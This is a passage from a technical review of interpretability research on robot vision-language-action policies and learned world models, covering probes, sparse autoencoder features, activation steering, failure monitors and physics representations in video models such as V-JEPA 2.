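In their revised study, Buurmeijer and colleagues found that linear probes could fairly easily read action-relevant information from OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5. Probes for gripper position explained 81% to 100% of the variance in every case. Upcoming actions were harder to read, and the gap between simulated and real data was larger than any gap between architectures. An early abstract had described these features as poorly separable by linear probes in OpenVLA but accurately recoverable in π0.5, which suggested that the architecture was responsible. The revised results no longer support such a sharp contrast. OpenVLA was also at a disadvantage because it received one image and no joint readings, and a probe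 for gripper position in π0.5 may partly be recovering what the policy was given as input.

The steering experiments used π0.5 in LIBERO and on a physical arm from DROID, a standard robot platform with a large public dataset. The table shows how often the robot did what the researchers wanted.

| Desired behaviour | Unmodified | Changed prompt | Value vectors | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
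| Grasp a wine bottle at its base (simulated) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a mug of coffee by the handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

In the last two tasks, the robot only had to pick up the right object, not finish the job. Steering clearly beat the prompts that Buurmeijer and colleagues tried. But on hardware, they fitted each observer to 50 rollouts of the unmodified policy on the same task, so these results don't show whether an observer would still work in a different kitchen.

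They also set limits on how high the simulated arm could lift an object, either at most 10 cm or at least 20 cm. Prompting failed to change the height, and choosing the best of 100 generated action chunks met the limit in fewer than 10% of rollouts. Steering did much better and added only about 1% to computing time. Clipping the arm's commands also worked well, although the lower limit needed a 4 cm safety margin. Engineers have little reason to change the network's internal features when they can write a limit in terms of position. Steering is more useful for preferences such as "by the handle", which are hard to express as a bound on the commands.

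### Memorised and general features

An SAE finds candidate features without labels, whereas a probe requires someone to decide in advance what to look for. But many of the SAE's features may describe little more than one training episode. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, a separate study from Swann's patching experiments, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many do.

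They call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event, such as a grasp, across many different episodes. A memorised feature responds to one episode or scene and often stays active through most of it. They describe each feature with four statistics:

- coverage, the share of episodes in which it is ever active
- onsets, how many times it switches on in an episode where it is active
- peak, its average maximum activation in those episodes
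- run length, how long it stays on each time, as a fraction of the episode

They labelled 30 features by hand, half of them general, and fitted a logistic regression. For LIBERO the result was

score = −4.20 + 1.89 × onsets + 1.80 × coverage + 0.52 × peak − 0.36 × run length,

and the probability that a feature is general is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Consider a feature with a peak of 1 that switches on three times per episode, in 90% of episodes, for a tenth of the episode each time. Its score is 3.57, for a probability of 97%. A feature with the same peak that switches on once, in 2% of episodes, and stays on for 80% of the episode scores −2.04, for a probability of 11%.

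By this measure, 97.4% of the features in π0.5's VLM were memorised after training on LIBERO, and 89.2% after training on DROID, which has far more varied tasks and scenes. The figure for OpenVLA was 99.6%. Swann and colleagues conclude that diverse training data produce more general features. That is plausible, but they fitted a separate classifier for DROID, so the two π0.5 percentages aren't directly comparable. They also acknowledge that a feature can look memorised simply because it responds to a rare kind of event.

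Swann and colleagues steered two general features in π0.5 by adding each feature's direction to every token. One is normally active when the gripper is lined up above an object. Turning it up made the arm go to the object and hover without grasping it. The other is active while the robot carries something. Turning it up made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, and in the soup task it ran into the basket. Each feature had these effects in three tasks, so neither depends on a single scene. However, all the tests were in simulation, and they report that many features with equally clear meanings had weak or unpredictable effects.

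Grant and colleagues add that steering a single feature can't separate an object from its usual place in LIBERO.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) argues that the high share of memorised features is partly a product of the method. Swann and colleagues mean-pooled all tokens for their main SAEs, and a person named each feature by looking at the episodes where it was active. Ahmed and colleagues trained on each token separately and fixed a list of possible names in advance, such as "gripper closing next". They kept a name only if it was correct at least 90% of the time when the feature was active in new episodes, including episodes from a task their method had never used. Many SAE features in OpenVLA passed this test, but no individual neurons or random directions did.

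This shows that OpenVLA has more reusable features than the 0.4% figure suggests, but not that most of its features are general. A large dictionary can contain many reliable features and still consist mainly of narrow ones. The unseen task also came from the same LIBERO suites as the others, which share much of their scenery.

In OpenVLA, fixing one named feature at a high value made the arm move in the named direction in at least 92% of steps for 12 of 14 movements, up from at most 25%. In π0.5, the arm moved the wrong way. Turning up the feature for movement along +x reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% for random features. The feature correctly predicted the movement, but turning it up made the movement less frequent, a kind of mismatch that *ObserverBench* describes. Buurmeijer and colleagues steered π0.5 in the intended direction, so the reversal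 may depend on the layer or on which tokens are edited.

### Features that change at key moments

Jin and colleagues, in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, start from the robot's movement instead of the features. They reduce each gripper path to the fewest points that, joined by straight lines, reproduce it within a set error. These points tend to fall at moments such as a grasp or a release. The researchers group similar moments by image, robot state and progress through the task, and keep groups that appear in at least half of the task's rollouts. They then rank sparse autoencoder features by how sharply their activation spikes or steps up or down at those moments.

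To test the ranking, they set one feature at a time to zero, using residual write-back. The table shows the average success rate on LIBERO for three of the sites they tested.

| Site | Untouched | Features that change at events | Features most active overall | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, VLM layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
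| π0.5, expert layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

The event-based ranking finds influential features in OpenVLA that a ranking by overall activity misses. It has no such advantage in π0.5's action expert, because suppressing almost any strongly active feature ruins the policy. Zeroing a strongly active feature removes a larger vector than zeroing a random one, so part of that damage may come from the size of the edit. When Jin and colleagues suppressed event features on tasks other than the one used to select them, success fell by nearly as much as it did on that task. These features seem to contribute to manipulation generally rather than control a single event each.

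Amplifying a feature can change a robot's movement without making the task fail. At 1.5 times normal strength, one feature in π0.5's expert made the arm lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher, and another feature, in a different task, raised the lift by 7.2 cm. The robot succeeded in all 50 trials. Curiously, the first feature came from the random sample, not the ranking.

Jin and colleagues instructed a physical Mobile ALOHA arm to approach either red or yellow chips, and varied the layout so that replaying a path would not work. Suppressing features in layer 17 of the expert left the gripper farther from the requested chips but did not reliably send the arm to the other colour. They kept the edits small on this robot because badly tuned ones can cause large, sudden movements.

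### Steering with whole subspaces

Success may depend on many directions at once. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* compares activations from successful and failed runs and moves the policy's activations towards the subspace typical of success. A conceptor is a matrix that multiplies the activation along each of its main directions by s/(s + c), where s is the mean squared activation along that direction in the data and c is a constant. With c = 1, it keeps 90% of the activation along a direction with s = 9 and 20% along one with s = 0.25.

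COAST raised success by about 20 percentage points in simulation and 40 on real robots, averaged over three kinds of policy. Further training on the successful runs would be a more natural alternative than changing the prompt, since the instruction already asks for the task. Activations from failed runs were more alike across tasks than those from successful runs, which were largely task-specific. A filter fitted on one task could therefore help on a new one if the policy failed in a similar way.

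The COAST study concludes that current VLAs have the knowledge they need but fail to retrieve it when generating actions. This fits the finding that π0.5 often locates a moved object and then reaches for its old position. But an edit that pushes the policy out of a common failure, such as a stalled arm, would also raise the success rate, even if it didn't help the policy retrieve any knowledge.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) uses a block-sparse featurizer, which gives each feature a block of several numbers, usually three, and switches the whole block on or off. These numbers form a vector whose length measures how strongly the feature is present and whose direction indicates which variant is present, such as a particular gripper position. An ordinary SAE feature has one direction and one number for its strength.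 This works poorly for something like gripper position, which varies smoothly in three dimensions, and an SAE tends to cover it with many separate features that each respond to one region.

The study trained an SAE and a block dictionary on about 52 million token activations and used them to redirect a policy from the object it was told to pick up to another one. Edits at the noun in the instruction needed an average of 2.2 blocks or 3.5 SAE features, but the block edits changed more numbers because each block contains three. In new scenes, the block edits reproduced 84% of the effect of patching the whole activation, and the SAE edits reproduced 82%. For edits to the image tokens, the figures were 85% for blocks and 97% for the SAE.

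The difference was larger when the edit stayed on for whole episodes. In 60 trials with three pairs of objects, the block edits made the robot choose the other object every time and finish the task in 93% of trials. With the SAE edits, it chose the other object in 88% of trials and finished the task in 75%. The objects and the basket were in random positions in each trial, so the edited features must carry the object's identity rather than a fixed location. This answers the objection from Grant and colleagues for these features. However, the edits offer no control beyond what we would expect from replacing "apple" with "banana" in the instruction.

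A feature can also help trace a behaviour to its training data. One block in π0.5 was active when the robot recovered from a missed grasp. The researchers fine-tuned a new copy of π0.5, leaving out the 1.4% of the training signal where this block was strongly active. They then closed the gripper by hand before a grasp and timed how long each policy took to reopen it. The filtered policy took 12.9 seconds on average, compared with 3.1 for the unfiltered policy and 4.3 for a policy trained with a random selection left out. (The study's text gives 14.3 seconds for the filtered policy and 1.9 for the unfiltered one.) The filtered policy still completed all 20 ordinary trials.

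### Predicting failures

A monitor reads the policy's activations without changing them. Researchers usually score monitors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla looked for signals of failure in the action expert of π0.5 on LIBERO. They trained a probe to read the direction of the coming action and recorded its confidence. For example, the probe might assign 95% to "left" in one run but 55% in another, where the activation also fits other directions. This confidence was the strongest signal of failure. Attention to the image was also informative, while the confidence of a probe for the gripper's state was less so. Probes trained on random labels did not provide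 the same signal, so the result depends on reading the actual direction. Yang and Mokalla summarised each signal over an episode, so their results show that internal signals differ between failed and successful runs, but not how early a failure could be predicted.

A failure warning is useful only if the robot can still recover. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) measured whether OpenVLA could still recover during failed runs on LIBERO's long tasks. They reset the simulator to saved moments in a failed run and let the policy continue several times from each moment. The point of no return is the moment after which at most 10% of these continuations succeed.

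Before that point, a predictor using SAE features reached an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for raw activations, but the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. With a low alarm threshold, it warned in time of 88% of failures but raised false alarms in 64% of successful runs. Raising the threshold reduced false alarms to 14% and timely warnings to 33%. Some of the predictor's accuracy may come from detecting which task the robot is doing. OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of attempts to put a book in a caddy but only 12% of attempts to put two moka pots on a stove, so a predictor that only detected the moka pots would beat chance.

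A failure monitor fitted to one kind of visual disturbance can lose much of its accuracy on another. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of the camera's view, which cut OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%. Within failed runs, a linear probe identified the steps shortly before failure with an AUROC of 0.972, compared with 0.496 for a baseline that measured disagreement between predicted actions. When the camera shook instead, the same probe's AUROC fell to 0.689.

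Ahmed and colleagues built a failure monitor from their named features, so each alarm lists the features that changed. In simulation with π0.5, it reached an AUROC of 0.991, about the same as a monitor using the full activations (0.988), and raised false alarms in 3% of successful runs, compared with 6% for the full-activation monitor. The alarm typically came 10 steps after the failure had begun, so the monitor was detecting failures quickly more than predicting them. On a physical arm, its AUROC was 0.70 for putting a pot and lid on a stove and 0.60 for stacking cups, with uncertainty ranges that include chance. The operator stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, which left little for the monitor to detect.

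The explanations were less reliable than the alarms. A language model wrote short notes on what went wrong, based on the monitor's record, and for OpenVLA these notes were correct about the type of failure in 15 of 48 cases. A simple rule applied to the same record did about as well. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors to their list of names, which does not yet cover enough stages of a task.

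## What do learned world models represent?

Dreamer, IRIS and V-JEPA 2 learn by predicting, so researchers don't first have to establish whether they predict anything, as they do with a robot policy. The open questions are what the models' latent states contain and how far researchers can trust their predictions. Most of the evidence comes from Atari games and short videos of simulated objects, where researchers know the true positions and speeds.

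### Where the state is stored

Dreamer, an agent that learns by practising inside its own world model, has a latent state with two parts. The first, s, is a vector that a recurrent network updates as a memory of earlier steps. The second, z, is sampled from a distribution that the network computes, and adds information from the latest image. Separate networks turn the state into an image, a reward, an action or an estimate of future reward.

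IRIS represents each 64 × 64 pixel image as a 4 × 4 grid of discrete tokens from a vocabulary of 512. A ten-layer transformer then predicts the next tokens, much as a language model predicts words.

V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, uses a joint embedding. An encoder computes a vector for each patch of space and time, and a predictor estimates the vectors of hidden or future patches. The model never has to reproduce pixels, so it can ignore details such as the texture of a carpet. Its 24-layer version turns 16 frames into 8 × 196 = 1,568 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. The encoder that researchers have studied does not take actions as input.

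Tools for language models have no place for actions, time steps or imagined futures, so researchers have been rewriting their code for each new world model. Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *One Lens, Many Worlds*, describe WorldModelLens, a software library that handles all three designs through the same few operations. Two of them do most of the work:

encode: draw z from q(z | o, s)
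transition: next s = τ(s, z, a),

where o is the new observation and a is the action, if the model takes one. In an imagined rollout there is no new observation, so the model draws z from a second distribution, p(z | s), which depends only on its memory. It can repeat this for as many steps as the researcher wants.

The two distributions also give a measure of surprise. Before a picture arrives, p contains what the model expects, and afterwards q contains what it infers. Surprise is the divergence between them:

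surprise = Σ q(z) ln(q(z) / p(z)).

Suppose z has two values in a game of Pong, "the ball rebounds" and "the ball passes the paddle". The model's prediction, p, gives 0.9 to "rebounds". If the picture shows a miss and q gives 0.9 to "passes", surprise is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9) = 1.76. Surprise is zero if q matches p. It measures departure from the model's own predictions, which may be wrong, so a model that predicts balls will vanish would have high surprise when a ball stays.

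Replay with an edit extends activation patching over time. The researcher records a run, changes part of the latent state at one step, and lets the transition function continue from there. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) did this with a joint-embedding world model of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. Editing the number that encoded the first joint also changed the second joint's number in later steps, while the effects of editing the second joint's number stayed mostly local. This matches the direction of dependence the model had learned, but the evidence is only example pictures, without a success rate.

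WorldModelLens is at an early stage. Challagundla and colleagues demonstrated it on one model, I-JEPA, a still-image predecessor of V-JEPA 2. They ranked image patches by how much attention I-JEPA's predictor gave them and by how much they affected its prediction, estimated with a gradient-based method. The two rankings had no clear positive correlation in three of four layers, similar to the weak link between attention and importance in VLMs. The library reimplements some other models, so results on those versions may not hold for the published networks.

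### Reading the state of a game

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) trained probes on IRIS and on DIAMOND, a world model that generates the next frame by removing noise from an image. The true positions came from the game console's memory. The table shows R² for Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse than that. The nonlinear probe is a small neural network, and each figure is for the model's best layer.

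| Property | Raw pixels, linear | IRIS, linear | IRIS, nonlinear | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Paddle | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

We can't learn anything about the models from the results for the paddle and the score, since a linear probe recovers both equally well from the pixels. The ball is more informative because a linear probe can't recover it from the pixels but can from both models, where a nonlinear probe does only slightly better. In Pong, where the scene is simpler, linear probes for the ball reached 0.97 in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND.

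In IRIS, however, most of this information comes from the tokenizer, which converts images to tokens and makes no predictions. Probing the tokenizer already gave an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer raised it by only 0.02. Zhang suggests that the transformer mainly represents how things change. This is plausible, but probes for position in a single frame can't test it. In DIAMOND, the ball's position is easiest to decode at the narrowest point of the network. In one later layer, a linear probe scored −0.27 and a nonlinear one 0.91, so the encoding is nearly linear only at some layers.

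Zhang also pushed IRIS's activations along the probes' directions. The size of the push correlated with the size of the change in the predicted tokens, with correlations of at least 0.96. Zhang concludes that the model uses these directions, but almost any direction would give a similar correlation, because a larger disturbance usually has a larger effect. Zhang did not compare the results with pushes along random directions, or check whether the predicted ball moved as the edit intended. The evidence would be more convincing if pushing "ball, horizontal" to the right produced a next frame with the ball further right and everything else in place.

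### Strong agents, weak models

A world model of Pong can represent the ball well and still mispredict its path. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained five agents, each with its own world model. They then froze each world model, trained a new policy from scratch inside it with the agent's usual learning method, and had that policy play the real game, where scores range from −21 to 21.

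| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Each row comes from a single training run, but the drops are large, and the pattern was similar in most of the 26 games of a standard Atari benchmark. DIAMOND needed too much computation to include in this wider test. Lu and colleagues also ran a policy trained in the real game inside each frozen model. DreamerV3's ball disappeared, DIAMOND's paddle disappeared, and STORM's paddle did not respond properly to actions. The pictures looked consistent, however, when the original policies played inside their own models.

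The original agents could succeed anyway because they kept returning to the real game. If a model wrongly lets the paddle return a ball from too far away, the policy learns to stand in the wrong place and then loses points in the real game. Recordings of that play correct the model. A frozen model is never corrected, so a new policy can keep exploiting the error. To test this explanation, Lu and colleagues froze the models partway through training while the policies kept learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER was less affected, Simulus did not get worse, and STORM showed no steady trend, so constant updating is only part of the explanation.

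The ball may also be too small to matter much in training, since it covers only a few pixels and losing it barely raises the average image error. Lu and colleagues added a separate penalty for errors around the ball and retrained the models on a fixed recording of play. Policies trained on the models' images then scored 6 to 12 points higher for four of the five designs, although the best average was still −1.0. *Do-JEPA* (2026) likewise found that a model's prediction error was a poor indicator of whether it captured the effects of actions.

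### What MuZero's model learns

MuZero's model is trained to predict only the rewards, the value of each state (the total reward expected from there) and the moves its search favours, so it doesn't have to predict images. If two positions always lead to the same rewards and the same moves, the model can represent them the same way. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) plotted the latent states of a small MuZero agent and found that states with similar values lie close together.

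In principle, a planner needs only a model that predicts rewards correctly for every possible plan. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested whether MuZero's model comes close to this in Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Lunar Lander and Breakout. They gave the model a sequence of actions and compared the total reward it predicted with the true total, counting later rewards slightly less. With a discount of 0.9 per step, for example, a reward of 1 on the third step counts as 0.81, so a model that predicted no reward would be off by 0.81.

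The errors were close to zero over a few steps of MuZero's own play and grew with the number of steps. They were also larger for action sequences that MuZero was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training gave poor estimates for the better policies that the same agent learned later. This limits what planning can discover, because a search won't select a good plan that the model undervalues.

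He and colleagues then let the search explore all actions equally instead of favouring those MuZero already preferred. This kind of search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout when it used the learned model, but did much better when it used the true rules of the game. MuZero's usual search avoids the problem by staying close to familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. The test was harder for the model than normal use because He and colleagues had replaced MuZero's value estimates with random play inside the model.

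*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) trained versions of MuZero that could also reconstruct images from their latent states. The states became less accurate over long simulations, but the search often corrected for this when choosing a move. The states were more accurate in Go and Gomoku than in three Atari games. Training a network to reconstruct images changes what it learns, so the standard MuZero may store less of the scene than these versions did.

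Results by He on rewards and by Lu on pictures both suggest that these agents model what happens when they behave roughly as they already do. The models are least reliable for untested actions, which for a robot are often the dangerous ones.

### The Physics Emergence Zone

Video models learn from much more varied material than a single game, so we might expect them to learn more general physics. The most detailed study, *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026), examines the encoders of three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and of VideoMAE-v2, which learns by filling in missing pixels.

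They first trained a probe at every layer to separate possible from impossible events in IntPhys, a set of simulated videos. In the impossible videos, an object vanishes, changes shape or abruptly reverses its path. Each has a matching possible video that differs only at one moment, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising the scene.

In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, accuracy was near 50% in the early layers and jumped to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through. Joseph and colleagues call this transition the Physics Emergence Zone. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers and fell towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 had a similar transition, but the smaller ones did not. A probe that detected shuffled frames also showed the jump, but probes for counting objects or classifying images did not, so the transition seems tied to tracking events over time.

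The next experiment simulated a ball rolling in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds, filmed from above. Probes could read the ball's speed from the first layers on, but its direction became reliably readable only in the Physics Emergence Zone. In earlier layers, information about direction was split across patches and depended on where the ball was. After the transition, single patches were enough to read the direction, and a probe trained on one half of the frame began to work on the other half.

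To find out what produces the change, they blocked attention between nearby patches in the zone's layers of V-JEPA 2.

| Blocked attention | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible | Image classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Nearby in space | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Nearby in time | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Both, over shorter distances | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Direction and plausibility both depend on local attention, while image classification hardly does. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the two abilities depend on the same local attention, but they probably share only some of the machinery. The block that nearly destroys direction leaves the plausibility probe well above chance, and the block that brings plausibility down to chance leaves most of the direction signal intact.

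### Is there a physics engine inside?

A physics engine, such as the one in a video game, stores a few numbers for each object, such as a ball's position and its velocity, split into horizontal and vertical parts. The engine updates the velocity from the acceleration and the position from the velocity, and it uses the same numbers for every calculation about the ball. Joseph and colleagues argue that V-JEPA 2 works differently, based on several results that vary in strength.

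The network may not store velocity in the same format as a physics engine. In an engine, a ball moving 3 cm to the right and 4 cm up per frame has a velocity of (3, 4), which gives a speed of 5 cm per frame and a direction of 53° above the horizontal. If the network stored the same pair, there would be no obvious reason for speed to become readable many layers before direction. The early speed signal may be something simpler than a property of the ball, such as how much the picture changes from frame to frame.

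Acceleration was readable as early as velocity, which Joseph and colleagues take as evidence that the network does not compute one from the other. But every ball in the acceleration videos started from rest, so a probe could succeed by measuring how far the ball had moved, without any signal for acceleration. This weakens the evidence. For example, a ball accelerating at 6 m/s² covers 1.33 m in the clip's two thirds of a second, the same distance as a ball moving steadily at 2 m/s.

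If plausibility judgments drew on a stored direction, the direction and plausibility probes should use overlapping parts of the activation. Joseph and colleagues measured the angles between the sets of directions in activation space that the two kinds of probe used. The average was 69° to 75° in most layers, where 90° would mean no overlap. But some overlap occurs by chance. At layer 17, the direction probes covered 13.2% of the plausibility probe's directions, close to the 12.5% expected by chance because they span 128 of the 1,024 dimensions.

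So the two linear readouts share no more than random ones would. The network could still use the direction of motion to judge plausibility, because the relation need not be linear. A ball that reverses its path is suspicious whether it first moved left or right, and a later layer could compute the change in direction and store the result elsewhere. The two sets of probes also came from different videos.

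The strongest evidence against compact variables is the number of dimensions the model uses to represent direction. Joseph and colleagues trained a probe to predict direction from the activations, removed what the probe used, and repeated this on what remained until the probes failed. Direction took up about 40 to 50 independent features in the zone and up to 80 near the output, whereas a physics engine would need only two numbers, such as the sine and cosine of the angle.

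This procedure can overcount directions. Suppose a network writes a variable x along (1, 0) and an unrelated number n along (1, 1), so the activation is (x + n, n). The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first to get exactly x. Removing that probe's direction leaves the sum of the coordinates, x + 2n, and if n is small, a second probe can still estimate x from it. The procedure then counts two directions for x, although the network used only one.

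The steering results are harder to explain this way. Joseph and colleagues edited the activations in layer 8 of V-JEPA 2 to make the ball appear to move at 90°, then measured the direction with a separate probe trained on other videos. The average error was 83° before the edit. Editing the parts of the activations read by one to five of the original probes left the error above 50°, and reducing it to 12° took 20 probes. Single neurons in this region respond to a preferred angle, and together they cover the full circle, but editing that circular pattern alone also failed to change the direction.

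V-JEPA 2's encoder therefore does not seem to store direction in one small, separate place that a researcher could edit like a variable in a program. It might still compute much of what a physics engine does, in a more scattered form. Joseph and colleagues used a probe to measure the effect of the steering, so we don't know whether the edited activations would make V-JEPA 2 predict a different motion.

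### Why another study finds direction earlier

*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* tested the same 24-layer encoder on 400 synthetic clips of motion in eight directions. A probe identified the direction with 96% accuracy at layer 4 and 100% by layer 7. One third of the depth is layer 8, so direction seems to be available well before the Physics Emergence Zone is complete.

Part of the conflict may come from the scoring. The probe in this study chose among eight directions spaced 45° apart. If the true direction is 90° and the activations suggest 110°, the nearest choice is still correct, but a regression would count the 20° difference as an error. Accuracy among the eight choices can therefore reach 100% even when regression estimates are poor.

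The type of probe and the layout of the clips could explain more. In Joseph and colleagues' own tests, a probe on the average of all patches could decode some information about direction in early layers, whereas probes on single patches improved abruptly between layers 7 and 8. A probe that can combine information across the frame may also learn to infer direction from position. If all the balls started near the centre, for instance, those moving right would end on the right, so the probe could identify their direction by detecting an object in the right-hand patches. Running both kinds of probe on the same clips, with starting points not used to train the probes, would show how much each factor contributes.

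Both studies found that the information is spread out. In *Causal State Variables*, the direction signal involves 57% of the activation's 1,024 numbers. It could still occupy far fewer dimensions, since even a single direction such as (1, 1, 1, …) involves every number. Removing the subspace at layer 7 had 43 times the effect of removing random directions, so later layers depend on it more than on an arbitrary part of the activation.

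The evidence that video models represent physical plausibility is less settled than the jump to 85–95% suggests. *What, Where, and How* (Musa, Forghani et al.) found V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 near chance on intuitive physics, although camera motion was easy to read. *Do Video Foundation Models Understand Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli et al., 2026) used IntPhys 2, a harder successor to IntPhys. A linear probe on V-JEPA 2 classified only 59% of clips correctly, and a probe that could attend to individual patches and moments reached 77%.

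Punzo and colleagues also shuffled the frames. For the original V-JEPA, this did not change the attention-based probe's score on IntPhys 2, so the probe can't have relied on the order of events. Shuffling sharply reduced performance on a second benchmark, which pairs nearly identical videos that require opposite answers. Sensitivity to unusual frames therefore explains some, but not all, of the apparent physical understanding in these tests.

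### Steering physical expectations

If a model has an internal signal for physically impossible events, researchers might be able to strengthen or weaken it. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) tests this in VideoMAE-base, a 12-layer model related to those above. A probe at layer 5 separated possible from impossible IntPhys videos with 70% accuracy. Alam used the probe's weights as a steering direction and added a multiple of it to every patch.

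A large enough edit in one direction made the probe classify every test video as impossible, and one in the opposite direction made it classify every video as possible. This was inevitable at layer 5, because an edit along a probe's own weights always shifts that probe's score.

Steering at layers 6 to 11 had no effect, which Alam interprets as evidence that the physics signal is located at layer 5 and earlier. But the probe reads layer 5, which changes to later layers can't affect, so the result would be the same wherever the signal was. The steering at layers 0 to 4 is more informative, because the change had to pass through the network before the probe read it. It still doesn't show that steering changed the physics that VideoMAE predicts. Testing that would require checking whether the steered model fills in the missing parts of the video differently.

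### Comparison with video generators

Video generators allow this kind of test because anyone can check the videos they produce. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, studied Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0, three open generators with 5 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers simulated videos of balls rolling, colliding or flying, added noise to them, and recorded each generator's activations during one denoising pass.

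Linear probes recovered speed, direction, momentum and gravity. Gravity is the most interesting, because no single picture reveals it. Probes on one frame's worth of the compressed video that the generators work on reached an R² of only 0.07 to 0.12 for gravity. Probes on the activations at the same place reached 0.41 to 0.81, so the network must have combined information from several moments. The information was concentrated at the ball, since averaging the 1–2% of tokens around it gave better results than averaging all of them. V-JEPA 2 seems to differ, because direction becomes readable from patches across the frame.

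In the collision videos, tokens from before the impact also carried information about the ball's speed afterwards. The network could have taken this information from later frames rather than predicting it, because attention in these generators covers the whole clip and the noisy input included the frames after the impact.

Kneifl and colleagues selected random seeds that produced a ball rolling left, then steered the generators by pushing their activations towards "right" early in the denoising. This changed the ball's direction more often than writing the new direction in the prompt, which worked for 30% of seeds in Wan and for 4% or fewer in the other two generators. This is better causal evidence than any of the steering in V-JEPA 2 or VideoMAE, because the generated motion itself changed. However, the steering vector had a separate part for each place and moment in the video, so it may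 have worked by adding a faint trace of a ball rolling right rather than by changing one variable for direction. Attempts to steer other quantities, such as speed, did not work.

Researchers disagree about whether video generators or joint-embedding models contain more information about physics. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) read physical plausibility from a small version of Wan with 81% accuracy, compared with 71% for the 24-layer V-JEPA 2. Punzo and colleagues found the opposite with another generator, LTX-Video, which scored 84% on the paired videos, while the original V-JEPA scored 94%.

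The choice of probe explains some of this. Punzo's figures are for the attention-based probe. With a linear probe, like the one Esmati used, LTX-Video scored 50% and V-JEPA 49%. Averaging over layers may also matter. Esmati and colleagues report the mean accuracy across a model's layers, and if they did this for V-JEPA 2, its early layers would lower the figure. With a third of the layers at 50% and the rest at 82%, the mean would be 71%.

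Esmati and colleagues also conclude that generators can "know more than they show", because plausibility was readable from the activations but not from the compressed video the generator takes as input. Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, points out that a generator computes its estimate of the finished output from those same activations. In models that generate human movement, most of the activations' apparent advantage over this estimate disappeared once the estimate's probes were tuned as carefully as theirs. For balance and flight, adding a layer's activations to the estimate raised R² by at most 0.01, although one model's layers had a larger advantage early in denoising. In Wan 2.1, a linear probe misses plausibility in the clean compressed video, but plausibility became readable after one fixed nonlinear step. The chance-level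 score for Wan's input may therefore reflect the limits of a linear probe more than a lack of physical information.

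## Do agents trained only to act form a model of the world?

Most robot policies, unlike Dreamer or V-JEPA 2, learn only which action to take. But predicting what an action will do helps in choosing it, so a policy might learn a world model without being trained to. Richens and colleagues proved that sufficiently general agents must contain one, though it is not known whether any given network is general enough. Most of the experimental evidence comes from board games and puzzles, where researchers know the rules exactly.

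### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Every move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written only as a list of the squares played. The network, Othello-GPT, was never given the board or the rules, yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because a copy trained without any game that opens on C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

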